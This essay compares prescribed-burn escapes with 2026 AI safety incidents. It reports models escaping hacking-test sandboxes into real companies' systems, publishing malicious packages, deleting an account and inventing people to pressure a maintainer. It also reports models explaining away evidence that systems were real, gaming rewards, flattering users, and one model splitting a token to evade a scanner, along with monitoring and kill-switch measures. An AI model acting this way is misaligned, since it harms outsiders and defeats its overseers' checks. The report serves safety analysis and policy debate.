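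Anthropic has done something similar for staffing. In early April 2026, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, which is a better rule than a fixed number of weeks. Anthropic says most teams had done so by early summer. But nobody had listed the hacking tests run by outside partners as a danger, so the criteria didn't cover them, and the July investigation found the break-ins there.

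A rival's launch date does not belong in the table. Like an expiring budget, it is a reason to hurry but does not show that the model is safe. A rival's finished release is different, because withholding a model prevents less harm when attackers can already get an equivalent one. The clause about competitors in OpenAI's framework relies on this reasoning. If several companies adopt such clauses, each may treat the others' lower standards as a reason to lower its own. The national burn standard has no clause that widens a burn's prescription because a neighbour burned carelessly.

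### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it helps less with working out what the results mean.

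Stopping becomes harder the later a developer finds a fault, because the developer has more work to throw away and is closer to a launch that customers and investors expect. A burn boss faces the same problem once the crew has arrived. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, for example by addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. A year earlier, it had not detected a tendency to cheat in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training.

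Testing time alone is a poor measure of the pressure to release, since a developer can test for months and still release on the planned day. OpenAI's decisions to hold back two models in 2026 are better evidence that a company can resist that pressure, though both came after the summer's break-ins, when it was unusually obvious how damaging another incident would be.

### Slowing down together

More than a thousand employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Nolan (2026) described the request as preparation in case a slowdown became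 necessary. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the companies in a letter to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction within nine hours. Altman also gave a more costly signal than an endorsement by announcing that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

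Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so an agreement needs penalties. The companies may instead be in an assurance game, in which each would rather wait as long as it knows the others are waiting. They would then mainly need proof that the others are waiting. The first step in Amodei's plan would provide some of that proof by having outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it kept its commitments. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require it of other developers.

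Several obstacles would remain even with proof. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers will overtake them. If so, coordinated pacing also has a window, which shrinks as the lead does.

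Antitrust law is another difficulty. Managers of neighbouring forests can share crews and agree on dates, but competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Amodei had already written that some forms of coordination would need government support.

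Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He agrees that commercial incentives produce a dangerous race, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown designed by the leader could protect its lead as well as the public, which is a good reason to have someone else write the rules.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, took the opposite view of regulation and challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's six-week delay at the end of November partly meets that challenge, but it is at most about an eighth of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

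## How a hazard crosses the boundary

Fire can cross the line even on a well-chosen day. The line is usually a strip where the crew has scraped or burned away everything that could carry a flame. A wide enough strip stops low flames, but wind and rising heat carry embers over it, and any ember that lands in dry grass or needles can start a spot fire.

Fire can also creep. If the crew has left a root, a rotten log or a mat of old needles running across the strip, fire can smoulder along it with no visible flame and come up on the other side hours later.

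Preparing the line can make the fire more likely to cross it, because the branches that workers cut can become fuel if they are left nearby. At Las Dispensas, the fire intensified in debris that contractors had left inside the unit, and shortly afterward embers started the quarter-acre spot fire.

### How often spot fires occur

The Forest Service's count of escapes leaves out most spot fires, but staff at Oklahoma State University have recorded them on their own burns since 1996. *Probability of Spotfires During Prescribed Burns* (Weir, 2003) reports 21 in 99 burns, counting any fire outside the unit, whatever its size or cause. Most came from eastern redcedars, evergreens that shed embers when their crowns catch fire. Burning oak leaves and grass that blew across the line caused many of the others.

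Spot fires occurred on about one burn in five, roughly 140 to 250 times the rate of escapes on Forest Service land. The ratio is rough because the vegetation and burn sizes differ, but crews evidently catch nearly all spot fires.

*Using relative humidity to predict spotfire probability on prescribed burns* (Weir, 2007) put the chance of a spot fire at 41.3 percent when relative humidity was below 40 percent and at 3.8 percent when it was higher. Those percentages imply 19 spot fires in 46 burns on the drier days and two in 53 on the damper ones. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. With only two cases, the true rate on damper days could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 13 percent.

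Every burn below 25 percent humidity had a spot fire. Weir calls this a probability of 100 percent, which is too strong if few burns took place in such dry air. With only three burns, for example, all three would have spot fires one time in twenty even if the true probability were 37 percent.

A burn can pass from the safer range to the most dangerous one in a single day. The online guide *Weather Conditions for Controlled Burns* gives a "rule of halves", by which relative humidity falls by half when the temperature rises by 20°F, because warmer air can hold more water vapour and the same amount of vapour is then a smaller share of the maximum. If a burn starts at 60°F and 40 percent humidity and the afternoon reaches 80°F, the humidity will drop to about 20 percent. The guide advises beginners to burn only when the temperature is below 60°F and relative humidity is above 40 percent.

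Experienced crews often burn in drier air. A fact sheet from Oklahoma State University lists 10 to 80 percent as the humidity a prescription might allow, and the Las Dispensas plan allowed burning at humidity as low as 12 percent. The lookout recorded 23 percent humidity on the day of that burn, less than half an hour before embers started the quarter-acre spot fire. New Mexico's pines may burn differently from Oklahoma's redcedars, but Weir's record suggests that the crew should have planned the afternoon expecting spot fires.

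### Why the land outside matters as much as the line

Fire managers use the term "probability of ignition" for the chance that an ember starts a fire where it lands. It depends mainly on how dry and warm the finest dead fuel is. If the probability is 20 percent and ten embers cross the line and land in vegetation, the chance that none starts a fire is 0.8^10, or 11 percent, so the chance of at least one spot fire is 89 percent.

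A wider line might halve the number of embers that get across, lowering the chance of a spot fire to 67 percent. Damper fuel outside the line might instead halve the probability that each ember ignites something, lowering the chance of a spot fire to 65 percent. The effects are nearly the same because the expected number of spot fires is the number of embers multiplied by the probability that each one ignites something. A crew that improves its line but never samples the fuel beyond it has dealt only with the number of embers.

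The vegetation outside the boundary also affects whether the crew can contain a spot fire. A spot fire in short green grass may go out by itself, but one in thick dead grass or a crowded stand of trees may be too big to stop by the time an engine arrives.

### Four hacking exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins between July and September 2026, after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises built by the testing company Irregular, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers to retrieve hidden information.

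Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | How it left the exercise | Its response to signs that the systems were real | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, then looked for another way to finish | Hardly ever considered that the machines might belong to outsiders | It used up its budget of text |
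| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public registry, hoping its target would install it | Explained the signs away as parts of a simulation | The session timed out |
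| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test environment shut it down, then searched nearby addresses | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company | The model stopped |

The Opus 4.7 runs reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and in one run the model deleted a user's account. The registry removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but by then it had run on 15 outside systems. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One of the firms leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.

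Only the research model stopped on its own. The other runs ended because they ran out of time or text, or no longer had a working target, much as an unattended fire goes out when it runs out of fuel. Anthropic and Irregular did not know about the open connection until late July, although the earliest incident happened in January.

Parts of the test setup made the problem worse, as the debris did at Las Dispensas. Three of the four models left the exercise after failing to finish it as intended. The false statement about internet access also gave Mythos 5 and the research model a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

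### How the models weighed the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that judgement for only about 1 percent. It could recognise the evidence, but its reasoning during the task was heavily biased towards the conclusion that let it continue.

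The researchers also used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing what it sees. They reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added stronger evidence that the registry was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. It still acted outside the sandbox about 45 percent of the time, as it had before. When they told it unambiguously that the computer was live on the public internet, it did not upload the package by the original route.

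Opus 4.7 responded more to signs that it lacked permission than to evidence that the company was real. In unedited replays, it acted against the real company 69 percent of the time. Evidence that the business had existed for years lowered this only to 67 percent. A banner forbidding access lowered it to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than attacking. A direct note from the operator lowered it to zero.

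The research model stopped by itself, which made it seem the most reassuring of the four. But when researchers replayed its run from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If something lasting kept it going in the replays where it continued, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

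When researchers told that model it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the exercise going. A working exit might have prevented two of the four incidents with very little effort.

Reminders quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when an instruction to stay within the exercise was the last thing it read, but in 40 percent when the same instruction came three turns earlier. Stating a clear limit at the start might work better, since the model would not yet be committed to a plan, but testers should not expect one sentence to remain effective over a thousand actions.

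### Rebuilding the conditions

In simulated exercises that could not be solved within the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic counted actions such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system as severely harmful. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in a fixed test.

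The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but that is a low standard. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, scored 22 percent in the same simulation. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the models' exact ranking, but a score of about 30 percent gives little reason to trust a model with access to an open connection.

Results were better in another test, which used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

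Mythos 5's poor results may be partly due to a training choice. Anthropic had developed exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It trained one version with these exercises and one without, and chose the one without because employees found it more usable. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake.

### When the internet is open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident after deliberately giving models internet access so that they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI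 found no resulting harm.

Unlike Anthropic's figures, AISI's show how often models with an open connection acted outside their limits, because every AISI run had an open connection. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs.

By contrast, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate in its advanced simulations at fewer than one in 10,000. Part of the gap may come from counting, since AISI included failed attempts and some of Irregular's simulations may have had no open connection. AISI's exercise was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible within the limits. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

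OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But AISI had not told the models to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. AISI no longer gives internet access by default.

### One leak, several developers

Meta and Google also had incidents in Irregular's exercises. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that a misconfiguration gave a Meta model internet access and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular said the misconfiguration was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed.

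*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. The exercise again used a fictional company with a real company's name. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. That is better than what Mythos 5 did, but Anthropic's research model also stopped the first time and seldom stopped in the replays.

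Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to anyone, but it missed a little-known website with the same name. A check can also go out of date when somebody registers a new site, so Irregular now thinks it should repeat the check before each run. A burn plan can go out of date in the same way if someone builds a house beside the burn unit.

### Relying on a single line

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. A burn crew with one fireline and nobody watching the ground beyond it would be in the same position. Irregular and Anthropic could have checked for open connections before each run or watched the logs as the model worked. Either measure might have caught the mistake while it was still harmless.

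AISI had even less of a barrier because it had opened the connection itself, and it had no monitor dedicated to watching the exercise live. On 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised action, data began to leave through an anonymity network and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

Anthropic has since added a real-time monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company says its blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. That is a useful minimum, but the monitors' developers knew what the incidents looked like.

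An extra layer adds much less if it fails for the same reason as the one before it. Anthropic tried an existing monitor, which reviews records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A second fireline a few feet from the first has a similar weakness, because the same gust can carry embers over both.

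The filters on the public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic tested them on, but they would also have blocked the exercises. A monitor for this kind of testing has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones, which is harder than detecting attacks in general.

### Weak security as dry fuel

Weak security outside the sandbox was the equivalent of dry fuel. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models got in by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords. Irregular writes that the company with the shared name lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily break into it. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

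Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model because weak passwords made the target easy. This is fair as a point about skill, but weak passwords don't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real.

Better defences limited the damage elsewhere. The software registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package, and the maintainer in the AISI case rejected the malicious code. But AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being alert.

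The comparison with fuel is limited because embers land wherever the wind drops them, while a model can search for the weakest target. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets. If one system in a thousand is easy to enter, at least one of ten random contacts would reach such a system about 1 percent of the time, while a search of 9,000 would find one 99.99 percent of the time. If owners fixed half of those systems, the chance for ten random contacts would fall by half, but the search would still succeed 98.9 percent of the time.

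Fixing a system still protects it, but moderately better security outside the sandbox hardly changes the chance that a persistent model will get in somewhere. The developer running the test therefore has to rely more on the sandbox, and on the model's readiness to stop, than a burn boss does on the control line.

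## Contingency forces, declaring an escape and rolling back a model

Once embers have crossed the line, the damage depends on how long it takes enough people to reach the new fires. The crew on site puts out the first ones. If there are too many, the burn boss calls for contingency resources, and if those aren't enough either, someone has to declare a wildfire.

### Who comes, and from how far away

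The contingency plan lists the crews and equipment that would help, the longest they may take to arrive, and the event that makes the burn boss call them, such as a second spot fire while the crew is still busy with the first.

These crews usually do other work while they wait. NWCG's burn standard lets two burns list the same engine if the local fire organisation judges that the area has enough cover. Sharing works on most days, but wind that carries embers over the line at one burn may do the same at the other, so both may need the engine at once. If a listed crew becomes unavailable after ignition, the burn boss has to secure the fire until a replacement is ready.

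In 2022, the U.S. Forest Service reviewed its past escapes and found that some contingency crews had become unavailable at short notice or were too far away to arrive in time. In one escape, help that the plan called for within an hour came the next day.

The agency has since required contingency resources to be available within 30 minutes on moderate- and high-complexity burns. Field staff objected, and one region began a pilot that allows longer times for low-risk burns. The limit is hard to meet in remote country. A crew averaging 30 miles an hour on forest roads covers 15 miles in 30 minutes and 30 miles in an hour. Cutting the limit from an hour to 30 minutes therefore shrinks the area that help can come from by about three-quarters, and some burns may have no engine within reach.

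Contingency forces a short drive away are little use if they are called late. At Las Dispensas, the burn boss reported several new spot fires at about 15:55, and by 16:15 there were more than the crew could contain. Forces 30 minutes away would have arrived ten minutes too late if called at 15:55. Had they been called at 14:26, when embers started the quarter-acre spot fire, they would have arrived about 50 minutes before the northern team began its last pass.

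### How delay sets the size of the damage

Suppose harm starts at size H and doubles every d hours. If people take D hours to detect it and another R hours to stop it, its final size is H × 2^((D + R)/d).

If a spot fire doubles in area every 20 minutes, and the crew and its contingency resources can together contain a fire eight times the original size, they have three doublings, or an hour in total. The burn boss has 30 minutes to notice the fire and call if help is 30 minutes away, but only ten if help is 50 minutes away. Doubling the area the combined force can contain would add only 20 minutes.

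In damper fuel the same fire might double only once an hour, which would give the crew three hours. Help an hour away could then arrive in time, so the pilot of longer response times for low-risk burns seems sensible. But it depends on correctly estimating how fast a fire would spread, and the Las Dispensas planners left the grass out of their calculations.

In AISI's incident, detection took far longer than response. The alarm came three days after the first unauthorised action, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but if there had been harm that doubled every 12 hours, it would have grown 68-fold over those 73 hours. An instant response would have reduced that only to 64-fold. An alarm after one hour, with the same one-hour response, would have limited the growth to 12 percent.

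*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that four days passed before anyone checked the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. At the same assumed rate, growth over four days would be 256-fold.

Harm rarely doubles at such regular intervals. In even fuel and a steady wind, a fire's area grows roughly with the square of time, and the fire usually slows overnight. But as long as the harm keeps growing, its final size depends on the total delay in noticing and stopping it, so a developer that needs three days to notice a problem gains little from a faster off switch.

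### Declaring a wildfire

A burn that crosses the line becomes a wildfire only when someone with authority under the plan declares it one, as the forest manager did at Las Dispensas. NWCG's standard requires a declaration when the contingency actions have failed, or probably will, and the people and equipment in the plan can't correct the problem by the end of the next burning period, the part of the day when fire spreads most actively. If they can contain a spot fire within that time, the burn may continue.

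The Forest Service pays for burning and for fighting wildfires from separate budgets, so declaring an escape makes firefighting money available. Managers can also get crews and aircraft that they could not get for a prescribed burn. That gives some managers a reason to declare early, as those at the Caples burn did in 2019.

More often, perhaps, managers have an incentive to wait. A declaration makes a formal review compulsory and adds an escape to the agency's statistics, and managers have to explain it to the neighbours. They face these consequences at once, but never see the larger fire that an early declaration prevents. A crew that has already caught several spot fires may also expect to catch the next one. At Las Dispensas, the declaration came 23 minutes after the spot fires exceeded the crew's capacity. That is fairly quick, but a fire that doubled every 20 minutes would have more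 than doubled in that time.

The usual remedy is to set the trigger for declaring an escape before anyone lights the fire. A plan could require a declaration if, say, three spot fires are burning at once or any one of them grows past an acre. People under stress then have to count fires rather than admit they have lost control. A trigger that is too low, though, will bring in aircraft for fires the crew could have handled, and managers may start looking for ways around it.

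A plan can reduce that problem by setting one trigger for calling help and a higher one for declaring a wildfire. Calling a contingency crew does not by itself lead to a formal review, so the first trigger can be low. The burn boss can send the crew home if it isn't needed.

### What a developer can take back

An AI developer that finds a fault in a model faces a similar decision, but has more ways to pull back because it can keep earlier versions. How much a rollback achieves depends on what the developer is withdrawing.

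| What the developer withdrew | Trigger | Time to detect | Time to act | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model update (GPT-4o, April 2025) | Flattering and overly agreeable answers | Up to three days | About a day for free users | Advice users had already received |
| Part of a training run (Mythos Preview, February 2026) | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards | Not published, but probably within three days | Not published | Flawed training tasks, until Anthropic changed them |
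| Access for foreign nationals (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026) | A government order after a bypass of the filters | Three days or less from launch | Hours | Answers already given |
| An internal model (OpenAI, disclosed July 2026) | Attempts to get around the sandbox and other controls | Not published | Not published | A public post that others had already used |
| Published weights | Any fault found after publication | Varies | No action can recall them | Every copy |

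The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released on 25 April, made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had it back by the next day and paying users were due to get it later that day.

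OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a three-day mistake could affect many conversations. The company had given too much weight in training to immediate "thumbs up" ratings. This made the ratings a poor way to detect the problem, because the users who liked the update most had the least reason to complain.

Anthropic's rollback of Mythos Preview did the least damage to anyone outside the company, because the model was still in training and no customer had to give anything up. The model had been piling on disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty, and it had also been writing to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic discarded the three days of training and changed the training tasks, because the old tasks could have taught the model both habits again.

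### The June order

Withdrawing access from some users can be harder than withdrawing it from everyone. The US Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone within hours.

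A burn crew can give up one corner of a unit only if it has already prepared a line around that corner. Similarly, a developer that may need to withdraw a model from one country, or from users without a verified identity, has to be able to distinguish those users from others beforehand.

The government and Anthropic also disagreed about whether anything like an escape had happened. David Sacks gave the government's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the bypass could help produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor, and that recalling models on that basis would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

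Later tests on weaker models supported Anthropic on the technical point, but they don't show whether the government was right to act before seeing the results. Because there was no agreed trigger, officials and the company had to argue about the standard and the evidence at the same time.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic would begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

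This is the kind of trigger a burn plan should contain, but it may come too late. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A lower trigger for a small first step, such as limiting the accounts that use the technique, would work more like a burn boss's early call for help.

### An internal pause

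OpenAI paused a model that only some of its own staff could use. The model could work unsupervised for very long periods, and it kept trying where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the company told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel. But the instructions for the public contest it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

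In another case, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so checking one action at a time was a poor way to detect the evasion. OpenAI's new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it.

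The company disclosed the pause on 20 July, several weeks after it had restored limited access. It closed the GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited the post, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The post described a harmless way to train a small model faster. A working attack method could have spread the same way, and pausing the model would not have retrieved it.

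### Published weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page and ask other sites to do the same, but the copies people have already made will keep working. The developer can't add a filter to those copies, because whoever runs a copy can leave the filter out. Stolen weights pose the same problem, and the developer may not know who has them.

R then has no upper limit in the formula above. The developer can't end the exposure, but it can warn defenders, who can still reduce the harm by fixing the software that the model could attack. Publication should therefore come after any stage that the developer might want to reverse. A long period of hosted use before publication would give people time to find faults while the developer could still roll the model back.

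Hardware controls might eventually provide another way to stop a copied model. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Without authorisation, a model on those chips would lose its computing power. Copies could still run on ordinary chips, which would take years to replace, so the scheme would have little effect until then. Whoever controlled the authorisations would also have enormous power over everyone else's computers.

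### Smaller corrections, and customers who can't wait

A developer that can only leave a model running or shut it down will be slow to shut it down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists intermediate steps: slowing the model, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security consider requiring such a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which would apply once there was evidence of a credible risk.

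Commercial tools already offer some of these steps. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a software business owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. Customers should test that claim on capable models, because OpenAI's model got its token past a scanner.

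Customers' dependence on a model is a bigger obstacle to rolling it back than the work of switching it off. Nobody needs a prescribed burn to continue, but a company may have built its products or security work around a model. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that the June order came with no warning or transition period and hurt cyber defenders. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which would have helped customers who could manage with a less capable one.

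A fallback also lets a developer act on weaker evidence. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost its users $10 million, and leaving it running could cause $1 billion of harm. On those figures alone, withdrawal is worthwhile once the chance of harm passes 1 percent. If users can switch to an earlier version and lose only $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, so the developer can act while it is still investigating.

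The older model has to work when the developer falls back on it. A developer could move a small share of traffic to it every month to check that customers' systems still run, and tell customers in their contracts to expect this. Customers that run hospitals or power grids would need more than that, because an abrupt shutdown could itself be dangerous. The bill therefore requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

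### Who can order a shutdown

The US government has already forced one withdrawal, using a law that was not written for AI models. Export rules let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. According to Rozenshtein, the government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time in June. He considers the legal basis plausible but is uncertain how well the rules fit AI models.

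Model weights are the clearest example of exportable technology, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online, and in January the House passed a separate bill that would extend the rules to cover it. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the government might argue that certain dangerous answers count as controlled technology, but its letter required a licence for the two models as a whole.

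The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order proportionate action after a serious incident, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down.

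A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the weights and its records so that investigators could study what had gone wrong.

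The bill sets its triggers in advance, but one comes very late. Unintended behaviour counts as an incident if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Other triggers don't require any harm, such as interfering with a shutdown or hiding a capability from a monitor. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If harm doubled daily, it would grow nearly 33,000-fold in that time, so the department would need faster warnings to make much use of its emergency power.

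The definition of an incident also excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing". Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. That breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed also began in tests. A test arguably stops being structured once the model has left the controlled environment, and the bill does define red-teaming as taking place in such an environment. The bill would be better if it said this explicitly, rather than leaving a court to decide the question during an emergency.

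An opinion article in CyberScoop opposes compulsory shutdown controls altogether, arguing that they could create new weaknesses across digital infrastructure. It recommends compulsory red-teaming, stronger security rules and clear liability instead. Such weaknesses are a real danger if an outsider could operate the switch. But under the bill, the developer would keep the switch and the government would order its use, and developers that host their own models can already turn them off. The objection is stronger against chips that need permission to run.

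At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it passes, it may not cover developers that only publish weights, because it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. The department could change that definition by rule, but an order to such a developer would still leave every existing copy running.

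## Fires that come back, and work restarted too soon

After crews regain control of a fire and the flames die down, logs, roots and deep piles can smoulder for weeks with little or no smoke. During mop-up, crews find and remove this heat by breaking open logs, digging out roots, stirring water into the ash and feeling the ground with a bare hand. They continue until everything is cold to the touch or, on a larger burn, until everything within a set distance of the boundary is.

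In late April 2022, an investigator of New Mexico's Cerro Pelado fire dug into a pile that a crew had lit in February. The Durango Herald reported that the pile held about ten shovelfuls of smouldering charcoal, which flamed up once the wind reached it.

Many escapes come days after ignition. The *2012 Escaped Prescribed Fire Review Summary* gives the ignition and escape dates for 11 of that year's escapes. Three happened on the day the crew started the burn, and the other eight came between one and 20 days later. Some of those eight may not have been old fires coming back, because crews may still have been lighting new ground.

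### Lower North Fork, 2012

On 22 March 2012, the Colorado State Forest Service burned about 35 acres in the foothills southwest of Denver. Mop-up began the next day. The State of Colorado's *Lower North Fork Prescribed Fire* (2012) reports that crews mopped up a 200-foot strip inside the boundary. According to Wildfire Today, nobody checked the burn on 25 March because the crew had already finished that strip.

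Forecasters had warned of strong wind and dry air for 26 March, and three firefighters were at the burn that day. They circled it several times and saw no smoke, CBS News reported. At about 1:15 pm, the wind carried embers out of the burn, according to the National Weather Service's *#2 2012 Wildfires*. The resulting wildfire killed three people.

The reviewers judged the 200-foot strip insufficient. Gusts reached 55 miles an hour, fast enough to cross 200 feet in about two and a half seconds, so an ember from the middle of the unit could still be burning when it landed outside. The middle had also become more dangerous since ignition, because patches of vegetation that had not burned on 22 March dried out over the following days, close to ground that was still hot.

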